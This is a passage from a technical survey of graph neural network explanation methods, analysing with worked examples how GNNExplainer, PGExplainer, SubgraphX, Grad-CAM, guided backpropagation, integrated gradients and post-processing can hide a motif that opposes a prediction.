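The team measured how often this holds by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording sign changes. They tested three GNN architectures with one to five layers, on five node classification datasets and three graph classification datasets. Only a small percentage of edges changed sign in node classification, but almost all of them did in graph classification.

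The condition fails in the setting where the problem came up, because two motifs that compete over a property of a whole molecule are a graph-level problem. One possible cause is that the graph classifiers used layer normalisation, which rescales a node's vector according to the spread of its entries, so a change in one edge weight can have effects that reverse direction. A few of these networks, such as the four- and five-layer graph attention networks on a sentiment dataset, were also no better than guessing, so their sign changes aren't informative.

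GNNExplainer's masks nevertheless stayed similar to the positive-gradient rule. He et al. suggest that this is because the penalties favour small masks with values near 0 or 1. GNNExplainer may therefore still keep an edge whose gradient is positive at full weight and discard one whose gradient is negative at full weight, even if that gradient turns positive at lower weights. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by switching the penalties off and measuring the similarity again. They also point out that their analysis treats edges individually, while GNNExplainer adjusts all of them together. For graph classification, the case that GNNExplainer drops opposing motifs rests on the form of its loss and the observed similarity, since the proof covers only simpler models.

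### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to produce masks for many graphs. For graph classification, this network takes the final vectors of an edge's two endpoints and outputs a number that determines how likely the edge is to be in the explanation. During training, PGExplainer samples nearly binary masks from these probabilities, runs the GNN on the masked graphs, and adjusts the small network to reduce the loss.

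The stated goal is the same mutual information, and PGExplainer has size and entropy penalties too. But the published loss differs in one detail that matters for opposing motifs. It compares the masked output with the model's original probabilities, where GNNExplainer uses only the predicted label. For a two-class problem with original probability $p$ and masked probability $q$, it is

$$L = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

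which is smallest at $q = p$. A mask that makes the model more confident than it was now gets a worse score.

With $p = 0.73$, the loss is 0.58 for both motifs, 0.69 for neither, 0.86 for red alone and 1.59 for blue alone. The ranking is the same as for squared error in regression, with the complete explanation best. Soft masks again give a line of equally good solutions, and the size penalty again makes $r \approx 1/3$, $b = 0$ the best of these. If the code passes in the predicted label instead of the probabilities, the loss becomes GNNExplainer's, which is lowest for red alone.

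PGExplainer shares one mask-predicting network across graphs, which changes the result further. The network scores an edge using the final vectors of the nodes it connects, and these depend only on nearby nodes. If the two motifs are far apart, a blue motif has the same vectors whether or not the graph also contains a red one, so PGExplainer must give it the same mask value in graphs where it opposes the prediction and in graphs where it supports it.

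Suppose the training graphs are an equal mix of red only, blue only, and both. With the label-based loss, the blue-only graphs favor a higher $b$ and the mixed graphs favor a lower one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $3 - 2b = 2b$, so the best shared values are $r = 1$ and $b = 0.75$. With the published loss, the red-only graphs require $r = 1$, the blue-only graphs require $b = 1$, and the mixed graphs are consistent with both. Because PGExplainer can't tailor the mask to a single graph, it could therefore highlight both motifs where GNNExplainer would drop one. If its training set contained only graphs with a positive prediction, the label-based loss would give $b = 0$ again.

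These calculations ignore the penalties and treat each motif as a unit, and they still need an experimental test. The graph datasets that Luo et al. used don't provide one. Their synthetic graphs contain either a house or a five-node cycle, never both, and they define motifs in their molecules only for the mutagenic class. He et al. leave this type of explainer to future work.

### SubgraphX

SubgraphX returns the connected subgraph with the highest Shapley value among those below a size limit. Yuan and colleagues restrict it to connected subgraphs because they consider disconnected nodes hard to understand. Two motifs at opposite ends of a molecule can appear together only if the explanation also includes a path between them. In one test, on molecules with about 25 atoms on average, explanations had to have fewer than 15 nodes, so two five-node motifs would fit only if the path between them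 had at most four nodes.

The search procedure adds to this difficulty because SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece when removing a node splits the graph. Removing a node from the only path between two motifs therefore discards one of them. On that branch of the search, the motif in the largest piece survives, regardless of the motifs' influence.

But even if the two motifs were adjacent and fit easily, the pair would score lower than red alone. In the running example, red has a Shapley value of +3, blue has −2, and the two together have +1. SubgraphX uses probabilities, which changes the numbers but not the order. If each motif counts as one player, the values are about 0.53 for red, −0.30 for blue and 0.23 for both. Blue therefore ranks below any irrelevant piece of the graph, which would score about 0.

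Taking absolute values wouldn't help, because the scores would be 3 for red, 2 for blue and only 1 for the pair. Any method that scores a whole subgraph by its total effect will undervalue a pair of opposing motifs, because their effects cancel. Yuan and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that scores a subgraph by the model's output on it. This variant would also score red alone higher than the pair, with a probability of 0.95 against 0.73.

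To save time, SubgraphX estimates a subgraph's Shapley value using only nodes within as many steps of it as the GNN has layers, which is three in these experiments. It sets the features of all other nodes to zero. If the blue motif is more than three steps from the red one, it is absent from every calculation of red's value, so red gets about 0.45, its effect on an otherwise empty graph. The average leaves out red's larger effect of 0.61 when blue is present.

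In one published example, a GNN classified a negative sentence as positive, and SubgraphX highlighted the phrase "truly going to inspire". This phrase accounts for the positive prediction, but the explanation doesn't show what made the sentence negative.

Yuan and colleagues describe SubgraphX for classification, where the score is the probability of the predicted class. If a regression output replaces that probability, the subgraph with the highest Shapley value is always one that raises the prediction. For a poorly soluble molecule, SubgraphX would return the group that makes it more soluble, unless the user first flips the sign of the output.

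### Occlusion

Occlusion also perturbs the graph, but it doesn't choose a best subgraph, so it keeps the opposing pattern. Without red, the score falls from 1 to −2, so red gets $1 - (-2) = +3$. Without blue, the score rises from 1 to 3, so blue gets $1 - 3 = -2$. These values equal the contributions in the model and add up to the prediction of 1. On probabilities, the values are +0.61 and −0.22, which no longer match the contributions but still have the right signs.

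This is exact only if the motifs have independent effects and each motif is removed as a whole. If the network still detects a motif with one edge missing, removing edges one at a time will give every edge in that motif a value near zero.

Occlusion can also serve as the first stage of a search. He and colleagues show that EiG-Search, a recent method that scores edges and then uses the scores to find an explanatory subgraph, gives each edge its occlusion value in the usual setup. These scores therefore include the blue motif's negative influence, but a search that adds edges from the highest score down would reach the blue edges last, after all the irrelevant ones. Plain occlusion has no search stage, so it loses the opposing motif only if someone discards the signs or displays only the positive values.

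## When do gradient-based explainers hide one of the patterns?

Gradient-based explainers show both patterns in the simplest case, a linear network that compares a node's red and blue neighbours. He and Mishne computed raw edge gradients for this network and found positive values for edges to red neighbours, negative values for edges to blue neighbours, and values close to zero for edges to grey neighbours. GNNExplainer had given both the blue and grey edges a value of 0. To get nearly the same information from GNNExplainer, they had to run it once for each class and subtract one mask from the other, which gave a result with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the raw gradients.

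If a model uses both patterns but a gradient-based explanation shows only one, either a processing step removed the other or the network isn't linear.

The choice of gradient also matters, even in a linear network. With edge weights $\omega_{uv}$, a one-layer network that sums over neighbours computes

$$z_v = \sum_{u \in N_v} \omega_{uv}\, W x_u,$$

where $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$ and $W$ holds the learned weights. Suppose red, blue and grey are encoded as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and $W = (1, -1, 0)$. The gradient with respect to an edge weight is $Wx_u$, which is 1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for grey. But the gradient with respect to a neighbour's features is just $W$, whatever the neighbour's colour. Longa and colleagues mention that one can reduce such a vector to a single number by taking its largest magnitude. Here that gives 1 for every neighbour, so node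 saliency can't distinguish either pattern from the background.

Multiplying the gradient by the node's features restores the values 1, −1 and 0. In a one-layer linear network, this product gives the same scores as occlusion, integrated gradients and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a decomposition method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

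Class activation mapping (CAM) and its extension Grad-CAM come from image classification. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted both to graphs. If $h_n$ is the final vector of node $n$ and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer, CAM gives the node the attribution

$$\text{CAM}_n = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot h_n), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

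In the running example, $w = (3, -2)$. The node carrying the red signal has the final vector (1, 0), and the node carrying the blue signal has (0, 1). Before the ReLU, their attributions are 3 and −2, which are exactly their contributions in the model. After the ReLU, the attributions are 3 and 0, so the blue motif looks like background.

Grad-CAM replaces $w$ with average gradients, so it also works when the layers after pooling are more complicated. For a graph with $N$ nodes,

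$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_{n,k}}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_n = \text{ReLU}(\alpha \cdot h_n).$$

With sum pooling and a linear last layer, every node has the same gradient $w$, so $\alpha = w$ and Grad-CAM gives the same one-sided result.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) included the ReLU in *Grad-CAM* to help locate objects in photographs, and found that localisation got worse without it. They argue that pixels with a negative influence probably belong to other categories. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, a region that lowers the "cat" score may well be the dog. This reasoning doesn't apply to solubility, where a carbon structure that lowers the prediction is as relevant as a polar group that raises it. For a graph with only the blue motif, the model predicts −2 and Grad-CAM returns a blank heatmap.

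One can fix this by leaving out the ReLU, or by running Grad-CAM a second time on $-z$, which gives red 0 and blue 2. Selvaraju and colleagues also use negated gradients to find regions that count against a class.

### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation to visualise what image networks detect. It changes how gradients pass backwards through the network's own ReLUs. Let $a$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $g$ the gradient that arrives from the output side. An ordinary gradient continues as $g$ if $a > 0$ and stops otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

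$$g_{\text{guided}} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } g > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that this rule can hide inputs that contribute negatively to the output. Suppose each motif detector in the running example ends in a ReLU, and the last layer sends a gradient of 3 to the red detector and −2 to the blue one. The rule keeps the 3 but changes the −2 to 0, so no part of the blue motif gets any attribution.

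The clipping happens only at ReLUs, so a network that subtracts blue from red before its first ReLU would still give blue a negative value. This is unlikely for motifs, since a GNN usually needs several layers to recognise one. The clipping can also hide a supporting motif. If a motif's signal passes through two negative weights, its overall effect is positive, but the gradient between the two weights is negative, and a ReLU there may clip it.

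*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) gives an example from a synthetic task in which a sick node infects its neighbours unless they are immune or the connecting edge is "virtual". One immune node had a sick neighbour, and the GNN correctly predicted that it would stay healthy. The ordinary gradient had a negative value on the node's immunity, but guided backpropagation highlighted only the sick neighbour, which is evidence against the prediction.

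The paper illustrates this with a single case and doesn't measure how often it happens. Some quantitative evidence comes from images. Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6, using attributions to choose which pixels to erase. Guided backpropagation did poorly, and they suggest this may be because it discards negative gradients.

### Absolute values, cut-offs and rescaling

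Preparing an explainer's output for display or scoring can hide one pattern, even if the explainer computed both signs correctly. The table shows how common preparation steps change attributions of +3 for red, −2 for blue and 0 for the background.

| Processing | Red | Blue | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| Set negative values to 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
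| Square | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Rescale to [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Absolute value, then rescale | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Taking the absolute value of the gradient keeps both motifs visible but hides that their gradients have opposite signs. Squaring does the same and also exaggerates the difference in magnitude. Baldassarre and Azizpour use the squared norm of the gradient in their main text, but their appendix shows the raw gradient because they found its sign informative.

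Rescaling is the most misleading step. It subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so the background gets $(0 + 2)/5 = 0.4$ and the opposing motif gets 0. On a heatmap that runs from white to dark red, the background would be pink and the opposing motif white. A reader would conclude that the opposing motif mattered less than atoms with no effect.

In their benchmark, Longa and colleagues rescale every explanation to [0, 1] and then turn it into hard masks at a series of thresholds. If a signed explanation goes through this procedure in the usual way, a threshold of 0.2 removes only the blue motif and keeps the red motif and the entire background. They also convert edge attributions to node attributions by averaging over each node's edges, so a node with one edge at +3 and one at −2 would get 0.5, although both edges matter.

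Many users display only the $k$ highest-ranked nodes. If they rank by signed value, the blue motif comes last, after the background, so it appears only when $k$ covers nearly the whole graph. Ranking by absolute value moves it up to second, but the cut-off can still remove it. For example, if each motif has five nodes and $k = 5$, the display shows only the red motif.

All of this is easy to avoid if the raw attributions are still available. But guided backpropagation discards negative gradients inside the network, and they can't be recovered from its output.

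### When the opposing pattern is saturated

Non-linearity is a harder problem because the raw gradient can be zero even for a motif with a large effect. This happens when adding the motif changes the output a lot, but the output is flat around the actual input.

The sigmoid at the end of a classifier scales both motifs' gradients by the same factor, so it can't hide only one of them. In the running example, this factor is $\sigma'(1) \approx 0.20$, so red gets 0.59 and blue gets −0.39. A very confident prediction shrinks both values further but leaves their ratio and signs unchanged. To hide only one motif, the flattening has to occur in that motif's part of the network.

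Suppose a graph can contain two copies of the blue motif, and the model caps their joint effect:

$$z = 3R - 2\min(1, B_1 + B_2).$$

The two copies are redundant with each other, and together they oppose red. When all three motifs are present, the score is 1. The sum $B_1 + B_2$ is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either copy has no effect and both gradients are 0. Removing one copy also leaves the score unchanged, because the other still reaches the cap. But removing both raises the score to 3. The example adapts a small network from Shrikumar and colleagues, who use it to show that gradients and single removals fail in the same way.

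Integrated gradients handles this case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $x'$, such as an empty graph, and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$. They add up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

Saliency uses only the gradient at the end of this path, where $t = 1$, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes. In the example, all three motifs grow from 0 to 1 together, so $B_1 + B_2 = 2t$. Each blue copy has a gradient of −2 until $t = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so its gradient integrates to $-2 \times 1/2 = -1$ over the path.

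| Method | Red | First blue copy | Second blue copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Occlusion, one motif at a time | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | +3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The equal shares follow from a property called symmetry. Two inputs get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have the same value as each other in both the baseline and the actual input. Another property, completeness, guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, here 1 − 0. The other two rows add up to 3 although the prediction is 1. Such a mismatch is a sign that an attribution has left something out, but it doesn't show what.

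How often trained networks saturate like this probably depends on the data. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on handwritten digits, which suggests that saturation was rare there.

For GNNs, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* provides a recent comparison. It reports how much of the total absolute attribution falls on the nodes that carry a planted signal:

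| Planted signal | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and its neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

When a single node carried the signal, saliency ranked that node first every time, while integrated gradients and LRP did so in 70% of cases.

Saturation would produce this pattern, because several nodes with a shared signal can push the network past the point where any one of them matters. A simpler possible reason is that integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so it favours nodes with large feature values, and the planted signals often had raised values. Comparing it with gradient times input would separate the two explanations. We can't use the comparison to study lost signs, because it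 uses absolute attributions.

It does include one LRP result that looks relevant. The $z^+$ rule, which passes back only positive contributions, was worse at locating structured signals than the $\epsilon$ rule, which normally keeps both signs. However, the $\alpha\beta$ rule was also worse than the $\epsilon$ rule, even though it can keep negative contributions, so losing them may not be why the $z^+$ rule did worse.

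Non-linearity can also make saliency give an edge the wrong sign. Removing an edge changes the score by the average of its gradient over all weights from 0 to 1, while saliency uses only the gradient at 1. The frequent sign changes that He and Mishne found in graph classification matter here too, because an edge that raised the score overall can have a negative gradient at full weight, and an opposing edge can have a positive one.

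### Max pooling

Sum and mean pooling send gradients back to all nodes. Max pooling sends the gradient for each entry of the pooled vector only to the node with the largest value in that entry. Baldassarre and Azizpour show the effect on a healthy node with two sick neighbours. The gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP each identified only one neighbour as a source of infection when the GNN used max pooling, but identified both when it used sum pooling.

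Max pooling is less of a problem for opposing motifs than it may seem. If the red and blue motifs use different entries of the pooled vector, each entry has its own maximum, so both motifs get a gradient. If they share an entry whose value is 3 at the red node and −2 at the blue node, the maximum is 3 whether or not the blue motif is present. The blue motif then gets a gradient of 0, which is correct because the model isn't using it.

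Max pooling hides only the extra copies of a pattern from saliency. Take $z = 3R - 2\max(B_1, B_2)$, where the network detects the first blue copy with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.9. Saliency gives −2 to the first copy and 0 to the second, which still shows that something blue lowered the score. Occlusion does worse here because removing the first copy only lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.9, so that copy gets −0.2 and the second gets 0.

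The choice of pooling also affects the predictions. In the infection task, the sum-pooling network got an immune node wrong when many sick nodes surrounded it, because the small contributions added up. For solubility, however, max pooling performed much worse than sum or mean pooling. With the better networks, LRP gave negative values to the long hydrocarbon chain of 4-hexylresorcinol, a moderately insoluble molecule, and positive values to its OH groups.

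### When one pattern blocks the other

Integrated gradients has blind spots too. Suppose the blue motif doesn't just subtract from the score but switches off the red motif's effect:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(3R - 6B).$$

Red alone gives a score of 3. With both motifs, the input to the ReLU is −3 and the score is 0. Blue lowers the score only if red is present, so this isn't pure opposition, but immunity works the same way in the infection task.

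Along the path from the empty graph, the input to the ReLU is $3t - 6t = -3t$, which is negative the whole way, so the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients gives 0 to both motifs. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem because the prediction is also 0. Saliency fails for the same reason as integrated gradients. He and Mishne make the general point that an inactive neuron has no gradient, so you can't tell from the gradient what an edge would do if the neuron were active. Occlusion gives the blue motif −3 but gives the red motif 0, because removing red changes nothing while blue is present.

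Shrikumar and colleagues designed a rule called RevealCancel for this kind of cancellation. It is part of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. RevealCancel calculates the effect of a neuron's positive inputs with and without the negative inputs, then averages the two results. It does the same for the negative inputs. Red's effect is 3 without blue and 0 with it, so red gets +1.5. Blue's effect is 0 without red and −3 with it, so blue gets −1.5.

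Researchers disagree on whether this is always an improvement. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar's team considers it misleading to credit only one input, because the minimum depends on both.

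Their experiment on simulated DNA shows that the issue can arise in trained networks. One task was to detect whether a sequence contained both the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs. In sequences with both, gradient times input and integrated gradients occasionally gave a clear TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less. These methods can therefore omit one of two patterns that determine the right answer, although the result isn't evidence about opposing motifs, because the task required both.

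### One score per class

A classifier with several classes usually computes a score for each class and applies a softmax to get probabilities. The gradient of a class's score can be correct and still miss the opposing pattern, because it measures how the input affects the score when the user wants to know how it affects the probability.

In the three-colour version of Negative Evidence, He and Mishne found no negative gradients for the red score. To see how this can happen, suppose each score is the number of neighbours of that colour. A node with three red and two blue neighbours has scores of 3, 2 and 0, and a probability of 0.71 for red. Without the blue neighbours, the probability would be 0.91. The blue neighbours lower the probability of red, yet the gradient of the red score with respect to a blue edge is 0, the same as for a grey edge.

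Binary classifiers have this problem too if they use two output scores. A network with a positive score of $3R$ and a negative score of $2B$ gives the same probabilities as the running example, because a softmax over two scores depends only on their difference, $3R - 2B$. But saliency for the positive score gives blue 0 instead of −2. Saliency can even have the wrong sign. Scores of $3R + 5B$ and $7B$ have the same difference, but saliency for the positive score gives blue +5.

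Using the softmax output would restore the opposing evidence, but Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the scores before the softmax because probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. They suggest subtracting an input's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to the class being explained. In the three-colour example, explaining the red class this way gives a red edge 2/3, a blue edge −1/3 and a grey edge 0. In a two-class model, one can explain the difference between the two scores directly. Both two-score networks above then give +3 for red and −2 for blue.

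## Does the model use both patterns, and what does a one-sided explanation get wrong about it?

A one-sided explanation is correct if the GNN uses only the highlighted pattern. A GNN can do this and still reach high accuracy whenever the absence of that pattern reliably indicates the other.

### Networks that learn one class and default to the other

Longa and colleagues call this behaviour laziness. A lazy network learns patterns that characterise one of two classes and predicts the other class when those patterns are missing. They found signs of laziness in two synthetic datasets while testing ten explainers on eight GNN architectures.

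In House-Color, every graph has one to three five-node houses attached to a random background, and every node is blue, green or red. One house is all blue in the negative class and all green in the positive class. Any other houses have random colours. The classes differ only in colour, so neither should be easier to learn. Yet for each combination of network and explainer, the explanations scored well on only one class. Longa and colleagues infer that some networks learned the blue house and others the green one, but none learned both.

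In Grid-House, positive graphs contain both a 3 × 3 grid and a house, while negative graphs contain only one. For the positive class, the explanations that best matched the planted motifs also best preserved the network's prediction. For the negative class, explanations that highlighted the house or the grid preserved the prediction poorly, and those that preserved it well included part of the background.

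The Grid-House result could occur without laziness, even in a network that detects both motifs perfectly. The positive class requires both a grid and a house, so a house on its own is no reason to predict the negative class. The reason is the missing grid, but these explainers can highlight only what is in the graph. House-Color is better evidence of laziness because its classes are symmetric.

But even there, a low score for one class may mean either that the network ignores that class's pattern or that the explainers failed to find it. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *WOMBAT* that an unexpected attribution isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

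The network's accuracy doesn't settle it either. Let $G$ be 1 if a graph has an all-green house and $B$ be 1 if it has an all-blue one. Compare two models:

$$z_{\text{lazy}} = 3G - 1.5, \qquad z_{\text{both}} = 1.5G - 1.5B.$$

If every graph has exactly one of these houses, both models give 1.5 for green and −1.5 for blue, so they agree on the whole dataset. They differ on a graph with both houses, where the lazy model gives 1.5 and the other gives 0.

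In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found that networks with perfect accuracy can also rely on something other than the planted motifs. They trained three architectures on four datasets, including versions of Grid-House and House-Color. In three of the four datasets, the average number of edges per node alone separates the classes. For example, BA-2Motifs graphs contain either a house or a five-node cycle. The house has one more edge, which raises the average from 2 to 2.08, so a network can get every label right without recognising a house.

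They compared attributions from integrated gradients with two references, the planted motifs and the nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average. The AUCs for BA-2Motifs were:

| Network | Planted motifs | Nodes with many neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GraphConv | 0.89 | 0.96 |

GESN, which keeps its message-passing weights at their initial values, seems to count edges, while GIN seems to recognise the motifs. Fontanesi and colleagues group GraphConv with GIN, although GraphConv's attributions on this dataset fit the edge-counting rule slightly better. On Grid-House, integrated gradients matched the edge-counting rule almost perfectly for all three networks. The team attributes this to the explainer favouring well-connected nodes when node features carry no information. That explanation is plausible, but the result also shows how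 hard it is to identify a network's rule from attributions.

The two teams also disagree about House-Color. Fontanesi and colleagues got AUCs of at least 0.94 from integrated gradients and CAM on all three networks, and concluded that each had learned the intended rule. Longa's team also required explanations to preserve the prediction, which may account for the difference. Running the networks on graphs with both a blue and a green house would be more informative than either set of scores.

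Switching to a network that produces its own explanations doesn't remove the problem. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such networks can predict optimally while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label.

### Testing four versions of a graph

A more direct test is to take a graph that contains both motifs, edit it to make versions with only red, only blue, and neither, and run the network on all four. The four scores give the effect of each motif with and without the other, as well as the interaction defined earlier.

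In the running example, $z = 3R - 2B$, the score is 1 with both motifs, 3 with red alone, −2 with blue alone and 0 with neither. Red adds 3 and blue subtracts 2 whether or not the other is present, so this model uses both motifs, and they have opposite effects on the score.

The table compares it with three other models that give the same score of 1 for the full graph.

| Model | Both | Red only | Blue only | Neither | Interaction |
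|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3R - 2B$ | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| $R$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3R - 2$ | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| $R(3 - 2B)$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The models $R$ and $3R - 2$ both ignore blue, so an explanation that shows only red is correct for them. $3R - 2$ has a low score by default. Deleting blue from the full graph distinguishes $3R - 2$ from the running example, because only the running example's score rises. Deleting red doesn't distinguish them, because both scores fall to −2.

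In the last model, blue weakens red's effect but does nothing by itself. Deleting blue from the full graph raises the score by 2, as in the running example, so the difference shows only in the versions without red. When the interaction isn't zero, one can average a motif's two effects. For two motifs, this average is the Shapley value, which GraphSHAP estimates for larger sets of motifs.

Trained networks won't give such round numbers, so a motif's effect should be compared with a baseline, such as the effect of removing random connected pieces of the same size. "Red only" should also mean the red motif in its usual background, not the motif alone. Longa and colleagues trained networks to classify graphs by how many star-shaped motifs they contained, then tested them on stars without any background. Every network predicted the class for three or four stars, even when there was only one.

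The test covers only motifs that someone thought to try. To benchmark explainers, one can instead build a network whose rule is known. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) does this with abstract synthetic graphs. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each detects one chemical motif in real molecules. None of the 14 has opposing motifs, but taking three times one network's output minus twice another's would give a model that does.

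### What removing a motif means

The four-graph test assumes it is clear what a graph without a motif looks like. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an edge from a GNN's computation. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of edges. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets its message to zero.

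The choice between deleting an edge and suppressing its message can even change the sign of the edge's apparent effect, because deletion can make a weak supporting edge look like an opposing one. Suppose a node averages the messages from two neighbours, 3 and 1, and gets 2. If we delete the edge with message 1, the node averages over one neighbour and gets 3, so the edge seems to have lowered the result. If we instead suppress the message by setting it to 0, the node gets $(3+0)/2 = 1.5$, so the edge seems to have raised it.

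Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if adding zero-valued messages never changes the aggregate and the weights on the remaining messages don't depend on which edges exist. GIN meets both conditions because it adds up messages without rescaling them. The methods can give different results on GCN, which rescales messages by the number of neighbours, and on GATv2, whose attention weights depend on all of a node's neighbours. Teufel and colleagues used a GCN in the first version of their RbMotifs experiment and a GATv2 network in the second, so the choice of method would matter in a retest.

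The team also measured the difference on nine datasets. They used integrated gradients to rank the edges once for each removal method, then recorded how much the output fell when they removed the top-ranked edges by each method. With GCN and GATv2, each ranking did better under the removal method it was made for in nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network. The GIN networks gave the same output under both methods, apart from rounding errors.

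The choice between deletion and suppression depends on the question. Deletion shows what the model would predict for a molecule without a certain group, while suppression shows how much the current prediction depends on the messages from that group. If blue's effect is negative under both, the conclusion that blue opposes the prediction doesn't depend on the choice of method.

Removing whole motifs raises two more problems. With mean pooling, deleting 5 of 30 nodes multiplies the weight of every remaining node by 1.2, even if the deleted nodes had no effect of their own. Setting the nodes' features to zero instead avoids this, but zero may be a meaningful value, as in RbMotifs, where features are RGB values and all zeros is black. In the hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues, a node with zero features can't send or receive messages, so zeroing is equivalent to deletion, but this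 isn't guaranteed in trained networks.

### Could the RbMotifs networks have ignored blue?

GNNExplainer sometimes highlighted only the red motif in RbMotifs, where the GATv2 network had an average r² of 0.89. We can roughly infer from the dataset's design whether a network could score that well without using the blue motif at all, but this doesn't test the trained networks.

*Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) confirms, for a dataset of this type, that the red motifs are worth +1 and +2, the mirror image of the blue ones. Assume that all four motifs are equally common and that no graph has two copies of the same one. The best possible model that sees only red motifs then predicts the average target for each combination of red motifs. How well it does depends on how many motifs the graphs have:

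| Motifs per graph | Highest r² without using blue |
|---|---|
| always one | 0.92 |
| always two | 0.93 |
| one or two, equally often | 0.77 |
| none, one or two, equally often | 0.53 |

The first two values are high because the number of motifs is fixed, so a missing red motif implies a blue one, and a model can predict well while ignoring blue. When the number varies, a graph without red could have a target anywhere from 0 to −3. RbMotifs graphs have up to two motifs, and a model that ignores blue could reach 0.89 only if more than about 90% of the graphs had the same number. The GATv2 networks therefore probably used blue.

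The GATv2 networks may not have used every motif, though. If graphs contain zero, one or two motifs equally often, a model that ignores only the weaker blue motif can still reach an r² of about 0.88. So if GNNExplainer omitted a blue triangle, the network may have ignored it too. Teufel and Friederich found that a MEGAN model assigned the two blue motifs effects of −1.1 and −2, close to their true values. This shows that a GNN can learn both, but not that the GATv2 networks did.

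### What the reader gets wrong

Suppose now that the model does use both motifs, as in the running example, and that someone sees an explanation with only the red one. The natural reading is that red accounts for the whole score of 1 and that the rest of the graph doesn't matter. That reading leads to these predictions:

| Change to the graph | Score the reader expects | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
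| Remove blue | 1 | 3 |
| Remove red | 0 | −2 |
| Add a second red motif | 2 | 4 |
| Add a second blue motif | 1 | −1 |

(The last two rows assume sum pooling.)

The reader expects removing blue to change nothing, but it triples the score. They also misjudge why the model gives the positive class a probability of only 0.73. Because only red is highlighted, red looks like weak evidence, but red alone would give 0.95. A reader who applies this impression to other graphs will underestimate red there too.

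The reader also can't tell what would reverse the prediction. They would expect removing the red motif to leave the model undecided, at a probability of 0.50, but the probability would fall to 0.12. Adding a second blue motif would flip the predicted class, but nothing in the explanation suggests this. A chemist trying to make a molecule more soluble wouldn't learn that removing part of the carbon structure might work as well as adding another polar group.

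Highlighting both motifs without signs causes a different mistake. A reader who takes both as support for the prediction will expect the score to fall when the blue motif is removed, but it rises. The reader still knows that the blue motif matters and is worth testing.

The reader's predictions would all be correct for a model $z = R$ that also counts copies. That model gives the original graph the same score as the running example does, so the reader cannot tell from the prediction or the explanation that they have the wrong model in mind.

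### Solubility again

The solubility comparison by Teufel and colleagues is the closest published illustration with real molecules. Their examples are molecules dominated by large carbon structures, molecules with oxygen groups, and molecules with nitrogen groups. MEGAN separates carbon structures from polar groups, which could help a chemist guess which part of a molecule to change. GNNExplainer's highlights show no pattern, so they don't help with this, even though they cover more of each molecule on average (34%, against 22% for MEGAN).

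Teufel and colleagues argue that the single explanations are much less useful for understanding the predictions. They base this on a handful of example molecules and didn't test whether chemists predict the model's behaviour better with MEGAN's explanations.

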